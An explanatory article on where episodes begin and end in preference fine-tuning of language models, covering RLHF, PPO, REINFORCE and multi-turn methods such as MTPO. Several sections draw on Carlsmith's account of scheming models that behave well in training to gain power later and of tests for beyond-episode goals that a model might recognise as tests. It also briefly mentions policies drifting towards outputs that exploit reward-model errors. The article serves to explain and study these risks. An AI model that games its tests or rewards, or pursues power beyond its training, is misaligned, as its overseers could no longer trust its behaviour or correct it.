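# Episode boundaries in preference fine-tuning of language models

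## What an episode is and why its boundary matters

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a language model that has already learned to predict text. They use judgements from people or other AI models about which of its outputs are better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they sample outputs from the first model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model towards higher scores.

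Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that supplies the last step, divides a learner's experience into episodes. An episode is roughly one complete attempt at a task, such as one game of chess. Episodes are harder to identify for a language model. An episode could be a single response, a whole conversation, or several alternative responses to the same question, depending on how the training procedure computes its updates. The answer especially matters to researchers who worry that AI systems might acquire long-range goals, because training doesn't directly reward anything beyond the end of the episode.

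### Policies, samples and rewards

Lambert introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes a state (the room is at 65°F), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward, which is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

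In preference fine-tuning, the policy is the language model, the state is the prompt (the text the model responds to), and the action is usually the entire response. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the policy assigns a probability to each possible response. A sample is one response drawn according to these probabilities, and the reward is the single number that the reward model assigns to it.

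In classic reinforcement learning, the environment typically ends an episode when the agent reaches its goal, fails, or runs out of steps. In language-model training, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, the episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-response token. The episode's length therefore depends on the policy, and developers who want shorter responses have to train the model to produce them. The ThinkPrune method, for example, gives zero reward to any response over a set number of tokens and lowers the limit from one round of training to the next.

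That rule clearly defines where a response ends, but it leaves open where the response's consequences end and whether any of the later ones feed back into training. One has to look at the update to determine that.

### The policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some form of policy gradient. In its basic form, the change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after one sample is proportional to

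A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the sampled response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response. The gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. The advantage, A(x, y), is a single number that measures how much better the response did than some reference value. The parameters move along the gradient if the advantage is positive and against it if the advantage is negative, and they move further when the advantage is further from zero.

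The formula follows from the aim of raising the average reward. For a given prompt that average is a sum over all possible responses, each reward R weighted by the response's probability:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y)

Nobody can carry out this sum for a language model, since there are far too many possible responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is

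∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This is again an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the trainer can estimate it from samples. The trainer draws some responses, scores them, multiplies each score by that response's gradient and takes the mean.

For tasks with several steps, Lambert applies the same derivation to a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. The trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the model's actions, and the environment's transitions between states. Only the action probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so the other factors drop out of the gradient. The derivation treats the distribution of starting states as fixed, so if a response changed which prompts the model received in later episodes, the formula would not credit the response for that change.

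When rewards arrive at several points in a trajectory, the multiplier for an action is usually its return, which is the reward at that step plus all later rewards up to the end, often with more distant rewards discounted. RLHF normally has one reward, at the end of the response, and no discount, so every token in the response has that same score as its multiplier.

The advantage is the reward minus a reference value, called a baseline, such as the average reward across the batch. Updates that use raw rewards are correct on average but very noisy, because each is based on a handful of random samples. Subtracting a baseline is the usual way to reduce this noise.

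A toy example shows how subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise. Suppose a policy has a single parameter and chooses between two responses, A and B, with equal probability. A earns a reward of 0.9 and B earns 0.7. Raising the parameter makes A more likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With raw rewards, drawing A moves the parameter by +0.45 and drawing B moves it by −0.35. Each draw of B therefore makes B more likely, even though it is the worse response, and the drift towards A (+0.05 per draw) appears only on average. With a baseline of 0.8, drawing A moves the parameter by 0.1 × 0.5 and drawing B moves it by −0.1 × −0.5. Both equal +0.05, so the average update is unchanged but no longer varies between draws.

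Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward does not change the average update. The probabilities of all responses always add up to one, so pushing every response up by the same amount cancels out. This argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated. The trainer can otherwise take it from anywhere, including the scores of other samples.

### Two meanings of "episode"

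In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether advanced models might behave well in training to gain power afterwards. Much of his argument depends on which consequences training rewards, so he needed to define "episode". He found that people use the word in two ways.

The intuitive episode is, in Carlsmith's words, "a natural-seeming temporal unit that you give reward at the end of" and that developers have decided to call an episode. It might be a game for a chess-playing system, and he remarks that one might call a chatbot's interaction with a user an episode in RLHF. This remark about how people use the word leaves open whether an "interaction" is one exchange or a conversation of fifty messages, and it describes no mechanism that would make either special.

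The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after a model acts over which training actively penalises the model for failing to optimise. Carlsmith's test is whether the gradients depend on what the action went on to cause. In his example, a model acts at time 1, the action yields some gold coins at time 5, and at time 6 the trainer applies an update whose size depends on the number of coins. The incentivized episode then reaches at least to time 5. Consequences that arrive too late to influence any update lie outside it, so a training run that lasts from 1 January to 1 July cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, and it may well have a much shorter one.

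The sensitivity must come from events that have actually happened, so Carlsmith excludes updates based on a rater's prediction of later consequences, even a very good one. He concedes that the concept is tricky to define precisely, and at least one reader of the published text called it confused.

Developers tend to choose intuitive episodes for sensible reasons. The reward comes at the end, the environment resets afterwards, and actions in one episode have no obvious way to affect the next. Such an episode will often match the span over which training pressures the model to optimize, but Carlsmith warns that calling something an episode doesn't make it that span. For example, someone might call the prediction of a single token an episode and conclude that language models never face pressure to prepare for later tokens. He understands this to be false, because training with the standard architecture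 gives a model an incentive to do computation at one position that helps with later predictions. In another example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developers keep only the agent that did best in the final game. Each game looks like an episode, but an agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have some advantage in the selection. Carlsmith expects outer loops of this kind to exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates inside them. He also discusses a day-by-day cooperation game in which the choice of learning algorithm determines whether an agent learns to help its successors. He advises reading the details of the training process and running experiments.

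Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* measures the incentivized episode in calendar time, but the natural units for a chatbot may be tokens or messages. A user can leave a chat for a week and come back. No tokens are added during that week, but if the score depends on the user's next message, the episode includes the whole week.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rival definition that does not refer to time, in which an episode is the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode therefore need not match a transcript. If a model does some work and then reports its mistakes for a separate reward, the work and the report belong to different episodes, even in the same conversation. The results of many separate transcripts might also jointly determine one reward, in which case they all form a single episode. Carlsmith's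 definition is the better guide to how far ahead training reaches, and the one to use in a dispute about long-range goals. Redwood's shows which outputs gain reward when others succeed, which Carlsmith's does not measure.

### Why the boundary matters for scheming

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model needs a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about consequences after the incentivized episode ends. Training doesn't directly pressure a model to acquire such a goal, but one can still arise. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and the two goals can earn much the same reward. A developer can try to separate them by offering the model a chance to give up coins now for more coins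 later and penalising it when it accepts. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands its own training well enough to recognise the offer as a test. The developer must also know when the episode ends, because otherwise they can't tell whether a goal extends beyond it. If the reward depended on coins collected over the following month, a model that gave up coins today for more next week would be doing what training had taught it, and penalising the trade would not test for a beyond-episode goal.

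### Three questions for any training method

For a particular method of preference fine-tuning, three questions locate the boundary:

1. How far forward do an output's consequences reach its own update?
2. Which other samples enter that update?
3. Does the output gain or lose credit for its effect on other samples' scores?

The question about consequences concerns time, and its answer gives the length of Carlsmith's incentivized episode. The questions about other samples and about credit concern comparison. A method can use more samples without counting consequences any further into the future. Time and comparison are easy to confuse because both make an update depend on something besides the output itself.

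Suppose a trainer samples four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The trainer uses the mean of the other three scores, 0.5, as the baseline for the best response, which gives it an advantage of 0.4. Those three responses are its comparison set, and its advantage would have been smaller if they had scored higher. But all four scores were available as soon as the responses had been written and rated, and nothing a user did the next day could have changed them. The incentivized episode is therefore as long as it would have been if the response had been scored alone.

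The best response also receives no credit here for affecting the others' scores, because the reward model rated each response separately. The response that scored 0.6 would have received the same score whatever the other responses were. A response could receive such credit only if its content changed another response's score and that change fed back into its own update.

A trainer can also lengthen an episode without using a second sample. Waiting a week for the user's verdict before scoring a single response makes the episode a week longer.

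## One prompt, one response, one reward

In standard RLHF, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends, so the score doesn't depend on anything that happens afterward. People compare responses earlier, while developers are building the reward model. During policy training, the reward model scores each response on its own.

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The models are long obsolete, but Lambert still treats their training recipe as the foundation of modern RLHF, to which later developers have added more stages and data.

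### Ranking responses to one prompt

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers, and its training set for the reward model contained about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Most responses came from models trained only to imitate human-written demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

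Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's sample prompts include requests for a story about a bear at the beach and for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. No labeller had to decide whether a good bear story is better than a good list of career ideas, so the data contain no information about that.

The labellers also judged the text, not its effects. Customers had sent the prompts, and the labellers could not see what a customer would have done with an answer. For a time OpenAI asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A labeller who considers consequences is guessing at them, and under Carlsmith's definition even a very good guess does not lengthen the episode.

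### Fitting the reward model

Labellers often disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts the probability that a person will prefer one response to another, and the standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

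P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If we write each strength as p = e^r, the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The gap between two players' chess ratings gives a similar estimate of who will win.

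The reward model itself is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt x and a response y and produces a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts its parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfit after a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same text in eight separate updates. To fix this, they treated all the pairs from a prompt as a single batch element and averaged their losses. The reward model then reads each response once, and a prompt with 36 pairs counts for no more than a prompt with 6. This grouping applies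 only to the reward model's training, not to the later policy updates.

#### The free constant

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives three responses to one prompt the scores 2, 1 and −1. The predicted probability that the first beats the second is σ(1), about 73%. For the second against the third it is σ(2), about 88%, and for the first against the third it is σ(3), about 95%. If the labeller ranked them in that order, the three losses are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.16.

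Adding 5 to every score for this prompt makes them 7, 6 and 4. The differences are still 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities and losses don't change. But if the best response to another prompt scores 3, it outscored all three of these responses before the change and trails all three afterwards. The labellers' choices give no evidence about which ordering is right.

More generally, if r(x, y) fits the comparisons, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits them equally well for any function c of the prompt. A trained network still has to output scores at some level for each prompt, but that level is a by-product of how the network was initialised and how it generalises between prompts. Lambert describes a variant of the loss that fits whole rankings at once, using the Plackett-Luce model, and there too a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out.

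OpenAI partly addressed the arbitrary level of the reward model's outputs by adding the same constant to all of them, chosen so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. This shifts the rewards for every prompt by the same amount, so the differences in level between prompts remain as arbitrary as before.

### Training the policy on the score

For the last stage, OpenAI used about 31,000 more prompts, all from customers and without any human labels. Ouyang and colleagues call the set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player pulls the lever, collects a payout, and starts afresh with the next pull. In the bandit environment, the policy responds to a random customer prompt, and the environment gives a reward "and ends the episode".

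The reward has two parts:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

The first part is the reward model's score. The second, usually called the KL penalty, compares the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the original supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT model to give a response, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23. This keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards odd outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. OpenAI applied the penalty token by token, and the token penalties add up to the penalty in the formula above.

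Both parts of the reward can be computed as soon as the response is finished. The reward model uses only the prompt and the response, and the penalty depends only on the probabilities that two models assign to that same text, so nothing that happens afterwards, to the user or anyone else, can change the reward.

OpenAI updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come, and uses its predictions as the baseline. The value function has learned from the rewards of earlier responses, so those responses affect whether a new response counts as better than expected, but they don't affect its score. The responses that labellers ranked influence the update less directly, through the reward model's parameters, which stay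 fixed while the policy trains. A response can't change another response's score, so it can't gain or lose credit for doing so.

Developers often repeat the whole cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, fitting a new reward model and training again. A response from one round can therefore affect the scores in the next. But the response's own update used the old reward model, and the policy-gradient formula has no term for this later effect.

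The arbitrary reward level of each prompt doesn't change the average update. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt is equivalent to lowering that prompt's baseline by 5, and shifting a prompt's baseline doesn't affect the average. It can add noise, however. If the trainer used one baseline for all prompts, every response to the prompt with inflated rewards would score above the baseline, and each update would raise the probability of whichever response the policy had sampled. The value function largely prevents this because it takes the prompt as input and can learn to predict higher rewards for that prompt.

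This depends on the environment choosing the prompts. If a response could influence which prompt came next, and the trainer added up the scores, a policy could raise its total by steering towards prompts whose score level happened to be high, even though the labellers' comparisons give no reason to favour those prompts. In InstructGPT, the environment draws each prompt at random from a list, so a response cannot influence which one comes next.

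### Video clips and the ends of games

The method is older than chatbots, and its earlier form required more care over the length of an episode. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task came close to matching agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

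The clips lasted one to two seconds. The reward model assigned a number to each time step, and the sum over a clip served as r in the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the simulator to an arbitrary state, so the two clips generally began in different situations. This makes a preference between them harder to interpret, but it also connects the scores of different situations, which comparisons between answers to a single prompt never do. The comparisons still left one constant undetermined, which could be added to the reward at every time step, and the researchers removed it by normalizing the rewards to an average of zero.

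A person judged a two-second clip of behaviour, but the agent learned to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over a much longer episode, so an action could earn credit for something that happened well after any clip containing it had ended. In InstructGPT the two spans are the same, because the labeller judges the whole response for which the policy receives credit.

Many game and robot environments end an episode when the agent dies or falls over. Christiano and colleagues found that such endings carry information about the task even when the agent can't see the true reward. For example, if a walking robot earns a little reward at every step and the episode ends when it falls, it has an incentive to stay upright that didn't come from human preferences. The researchers removed all variable-length episodes so that their agents would learn only from people. In the robotics tasks, they replaced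 the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn like any other part of the reward. In the Atari games, they still reset the game after a loss but hid the reset from the agent, so that it in effect experienced one continuous episode.

The free constant is another reason to be careful with episodes of variable length. When rewards arrive at every step, adding 1 to each gives a 100-step episode 100 extra points and a 10-step episode only 10, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Subtracting 1 from each encourages it to finish quickly. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show which of these is right. InstructGPT avoids the problem by adding the reward model's score once per response, whatever the length.

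Language models still end their own episodes, however, and an ending can again bring rewards that no labeller chose. Developers usually set a hard limit on response length to save computing time. A response that hits the limit stops in mid-sentence, and its score is unpredictable because the reward model was trained on few texts like it. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach the end-of-response token and giving the rest a fixed penalty. The developer adds this penalty to the reward, and it is much like the penalty for robots that leave their permitted range.

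### One action or a sequence of tokens

The word "bandit" implies that a response is a single action. PPO, which OpenAI used inside its bandit environment, treats the same response as a series of actions. This is a Markov decision process, in which actions lead from one state to another and produce rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action appends the next token. The reward at each step is only the KL penalty until the last token, when the reward model's score is added.

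The two pictures have more in common than their names suggest. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Without the KL penalty, every token's multiplier is the final reward R. The tokens' updates then sum to R · ∇ log π(y | x), which is the update for the whole response treated as a single action.

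A difference appears when the baseline changes from token to token. In one of Lambert's illustrations, a response ends with a reward of 0.73. At six points in the response, the value function predicts 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, rising as a good outcome becomes clearer. Subtracting each prediction from the reward gives advantages of 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Early tokens get most of the credit, and the last gets none because the prediction already equals the reward. A method that treated the response as one action and used 0.45 as its baseline would give every token 0.28.

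The token view moves credit around within the response. This doesn't change the average update, provided that each token's baseline depends only on the text before that token. The KL penalty also makes little difference. A token's return leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, which it could not have affected.

PPO usually also replaces part of the actual return with the value function's predictions for later tokens. A setting called λ controls how much. At λ = 1 the trainer uses the full return. Lower values reduce noise but introduce the value function's errors, which can change the average update. This doesn't lengthen the episode, because the value function is trained to predict rewards only up to the end of the response. Under either description, the episode starts with the same prompt and ends at the same final token.

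Developers of RLHF systems almost always switch discounting off. Discounting makes sense when an agent has to weigh a reward now against one much later, but Lambert points out that in RLHF the reward model scores the response as a whole, so giving its earlier tokens less weight would be arbitrary.

#### The case for a single action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary. An unfinished response has no real reward, only its share of the KL penalty, and the effect of each token is certain because it is always just added to the text. The process can therefore be reduced to two states, the prompt and the finished response, with one action between them. Developers can then do without the value function, one of the four large models that PPO may need in memory at once.

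To test this they trained two open models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, on a summarisation dataset (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). One method was REINFORCE, the oldest and plainest policy-gradient algorithm, with the whole response as the action and a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Another, which they call vanilla policy gradient, uses the same kind of estimate token by token with a learned baseline. The third was PPO. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's output beat a reference answer from the dataset:

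| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | Whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

PPO's poor performance is the most striking result but the weakest evidence about the choice of action, because PPO differs from REINFORCE in several ways at once, including the value of λ and the limit on the size of updates. In a separate experiment, Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1, which suggests that errors in the value function's predictions lowered the reward. The Llama model that PPO trained on dialogue also wrote answers averaging about 16 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE, so this training run may simply have gone badly.

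The comparison between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient is much more relevant, and its gaps are 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points, all in favour of treating the whole response as one action. The two methods also use different baselines, and the researchers did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones, so I would be wary of reading much into gaps of this size.

Still, they are good evidence that modelling each token brought no benefit. The leave-one-out estimator, a variant that draws several responses per prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as each one's baseline, did better than all three.

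The argument covers only rewards for complete responses. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test rewards for intermediate steps, which would give a token-level method feedback on parts of a response.

### Conversations cut into prompts

The single-response episode also handles conversations with several turns, without any change to the mathematics. Chat made up about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, and it is now the most familiar use of language models. Software called a chat template joins the messages into one text, marks who wrote each one, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The whole conversation so far is then the prompt, and the assistant's next message is the response.

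Lambert describes how developers turn recorded conversations into training data. Normally a person gives a preference only on the last response. Sometimes the person compares two candidates at every turn, in which case the conversation carries on from the preferred one. Developers commonly then "unroll" the conversation into several prompts. Take a chat in which the user sends three messages:

- The first prompt contains the user's first message.
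- The second contains that message, the assistant's reply and the user's second message.
- The third contains everything up to the user's third message.

Each prompt gets its own response and its own score. The assistant's first reply is part of the second prompt, but the trainer masks earlier turns by leaving their tokens out of the loss, so the second response's score is not used to train the first reply.

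Suppose the assistant's first reply is a clarifying question, and the user's answer makes an excellent second reply possible. The second reply's score counts only towards the second reply. The reward model scores the clarifying question separately, based only on the user's opening message and the question itself. Labellers may well have liked such questions because they expected them to help, and the reward model can learn that preference. But whether this question helped this user does not affect the question's update.

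During policy training, an episode usually ends after the policy answers one prompt from the dataset, and no user replies. Any assistant messages in a longer prompt are recorded text, which an earlier version of the model or a different model may have written. Prompts from later in a conversation stay the same even if the current policy would have opened it differently.

Lambert still treats this as the standard formulation in the September 2026 edition of his book. He counts one prompt and one completion as a complete episode, and says the completion typically does not determine the next prompt. He says developers can also model several turns as a longer episode. It is hard to know how often the leading companies do this, because they have not released full details of how they train their most complex models. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again as developers train agents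 that call tools, run code and browse the web, because each of those steps is a separate decision with its own later consequences.

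## Rewards for whole conversations

A trainer who treats a conversation as one episode scores the finished conversation and uses that score to train the model on every message it wrote. A clarifying question can then earn credit for the good answer it made possible. However, somebody has to play the user throughout training, and a single score at the end gives little information about which messages were responsible for it.

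### The conversation as a decision process

The state is the dialogue so far, and the action is the model's entire next message. The user then replies, and the dialogue with both messages added is the next state. After the last turn, a judge scores the result. A conversation with H turns is the sequence

x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_H, y_H, x_{H+1}

where x_h is the dialogue at the start of turn h, y_h is the model's message, and x_{H+1} is the finished conversation. Setting H to 1 gives the bandit formulation again.

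An episode that covers a whole conversation includes the user's replies, which the policy can influence but not determine. The user may answer a question, ignore it, lose patience or leave. In the token-by-token view of a single response, adding a token to the text has only one possible result.

As with any trajectory, only the policy's own probabilities enter the gradient of the average final reward R:

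∇J = E[ R · ( ∇ log π(y_1 | x_1) + … + ∇ log π(y_H | x_H) ) ]

where E[…] is the average over sampled conversations. Every message has the same multiplier. The user's replies contribute no gradient of their own, but they change R, and through R they affect the updates of messages that came before them.

The incentivized episode is the whole conversation for the opening message, but only the time between the message and the verdict for the closing one. A model trained this way might learn to give an unwelcome reply at the second turn because it leads to a better tenth turn. This would not indicate a beyond-episode goal, because the tenth turn counts towards the second turn's update.

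### A question that pays off later

Suppose a user asks how to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet without saying which program they use. Of these users, 60% have program A and 40% have program B. The policy either guesses A and gives full instructions, or asks which program the user has. At first, it does each half the time.

A reward model given only the request and the reply scores the guess 0.6, because it looks complete, and the question 0.4. With their average of 0.5 as the baseline, the guess has an advantage of +0.1 and the question −0.1, so the policy learns to stop asking.

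Now let the conversations finish before anyone scores them:

- The guess is right 60% of the time, and those conversations score 0.9. Otherwise the user has to come back and complain, and the score is 0.2. The average is 0.62.
- Of the users who get the question, 90% answer it. The policy then gives the right instructions and the conversation scores 0.8, slightly less than a lucky guess because of the extra message. The other 10% leave, for a score of 0.1. The average is 0.73.

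The baseline is now 0.675. The question has an average advantage of +0.055 and the guess −0.055, so training teaches the policy to ask.

The new signal is noisier. A lucky guess scores 0.225 above the baseline, so three out of five updates after a guess make guessing more likely. Guessing becomes less likely on average only because wrong guesses fall further from the baseline, at 0.475 below it. The question's value also depends on what the policy does with the answer. If the policy gave the right instructions only two times in three after getting the answer, and scored 0.2 the rest of the time, the question's average would drop to 0.55 and guessing would be better. The right amount of credit for an early message therefore changes as the policy's later messages improve.

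In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use clarifying questions to argue for judging only finished conversations. Users usually want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask a question first. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. Their other example is a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake at that turn but may be part of a good strategy.

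### Comparing finished conversations

Shani and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), in which the policy holds two separate conversations with the user from the same starting context. A preference model, trained beforehand on judged pairs, takes both finished conversations as input and outputs the probability that the first is better. The method uses no judgments of individual messages.

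MTPO is designed to find a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time (a Nash equilibrium), after a penalty for drifting from a reference model. It doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each conversation has a hidden score.

To update a message in the middle of a conversation, the trainer needs an estimate of what that message is worth. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Q-function, which gives the expected total of future rewards after taking a particular action in a particular state. Leaving out the penalty, MTPO's version is

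Q(x_h, y_h) = P( the conversation that continues from x_h and y_h beats one held by π′ )

The policy continues from x_h, which may be halfway through a dialogue, but the comparison policy π′ starts again from the beginning. This may be surprising, since starting both from x_h would compare two ways of continuing from the same point.

The choice of starting point can change which message looks better. Suppose a lesson has gone badly and the teacher can respond cautiously or boldly. The cautious reply always leads to a mediocre lesson, while the bold one leads to a good lesson half the time and a terrible one otherwise. If a judge compares the two endings with each other, each wins about half the time. MTPO instead compares each ending with those of all the conversations the policy could have had from the start, including those that would never have reached this state. Suppose these lessons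 are usually better than mediocre, so that the mediocre ending wins only 10% of the time, the good ending wins 80% and the terrible one never wins. The bold reply then wins 40% of the time on average, so MTPO favours it.

At each iteration, the new probability of a message y in state x is proportional to

μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1 − αη) · e^(η · Q(x, y))

μ is the reference model, π is the current policy, α sets the strength of the pull towards the reference, and η is the step size. The comparison policy inside Q is the current policy, so the model improves through comparisons between its own conversations. Shani and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the Nash equilibrium, and that the distance to it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of iterations. The proof assumes exact Q-values for every state. The version for language models uses a value network to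 estimate them from sampled conversations, and it leaves out one of the terms that keep successive policies close together.

Each conversation in a pair is scored against the other, so it scores higher when the other is worse. But the policy can't use one conversation to make the other worse, because it conducts them separately.

### Lessons for a simulated student

To test MTPO, the researchers built Education Dialogue, in which the trained model plays a teacher and a second, fixed model plays the student. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons, on topics such as photosynthesis and the French Revolution. Each student prefers a certain way of learning, such as lectures or hands-on activities, and may become rude or anxious when taught differently. The teacher isn't told this preference in advance, so it benefits from finding it out.

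The teachers and students were T5 models with 770 million parameters (T5-Large) or 3 billion (T5-XL), small for 2024. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training and judged the results, with no human raters. Its prompt listed criteria "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic": clear explanations, enthusiasm and a student who feels free to ask questions. The reward was therefore for a pleasant and lively lesson.

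Shani and colleagues compared MTPO with two single-turn baselines. In both, the policy writes two candidate replies at the same point in a lesson. In single-turn-reward, Gemini predicts which reply will lead to the better lesson. In single-turn-value, the trainer simulates a continuation of the lesson from each reply, and Gemini compares the results. The researchers also built multi-turn RLHF, which scores finished conversations with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and otherwise trains the same way as MTPO.

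Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison in the table. "Single-turn RLHF" is the single-turn-reward baseline, and MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that compares conversations from a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

| Comparison | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ preferred to single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
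| MTPO-τ preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The published table gives 95.1% for the T5-XL entry shown as a range, but its mirror entry implies 93.1%.)

The comparison between the two forms of RLHF best shows the effect of a longer episode, because both use a Bradley-Terry reward. For T5-Large, the effect is small. In a separate evaluation with a smaller judge and three training runs per method, the same comparison gave 60.1%, with a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs of runs, so a lead of 4.8 points could easily come from one lucky run. MTPO-τ's much larger lead also reflects its different way of using preferences. For T5-XL, the longer episode seems to have helped a great deal.

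The single-turn-value baseline appears only in the evaluation with the smaller judge. It did no better there than asking Gemini for a prediction. The judge preferred its RLHF version to the prediction-based one 48.5% of the time. Both multi-turn RLHF (59.2%) and MTPO-τ (63.4%) beat it. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates from continuations go out of date as the policy changes, as happened with the clarifying question when the policy's later replies got worse.

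In the Car Dealer experiment, preferences between finished conversations were nearly as useful for training as a true numerical reward. A dealer tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible, and another model reads the price from the finished conversation. Reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO, which received only preferences between pairs of sales conversations, reached 57.1 when it could query the source of the preferences during training and 58.6 when it used a preference model fitted in advance. Multi-turn RLHF with a fitted reward model reached 53.2. Each figure is an average over five runs, with a margin of error of 0.3 or less.

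### Who plays the user

The customer and the student were both language models, as are the users in most experiments of this kind, because training needs far more conversations than people can supply. Simulating users inaccurately changes which messages score well. In the spreadsheet example, if the simulated user always answers, the question's average score rises from 0.73 to 0.8, so a policy would learn to ask more often than real users would like.

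In *MIMESIS*, a research paper from Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.5, with different users. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but 82.4–84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. Such models make unusually cooperative users because their developers trained them to be helpful and explicit. Two smaller pretrained models had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success rate by about 15 points.

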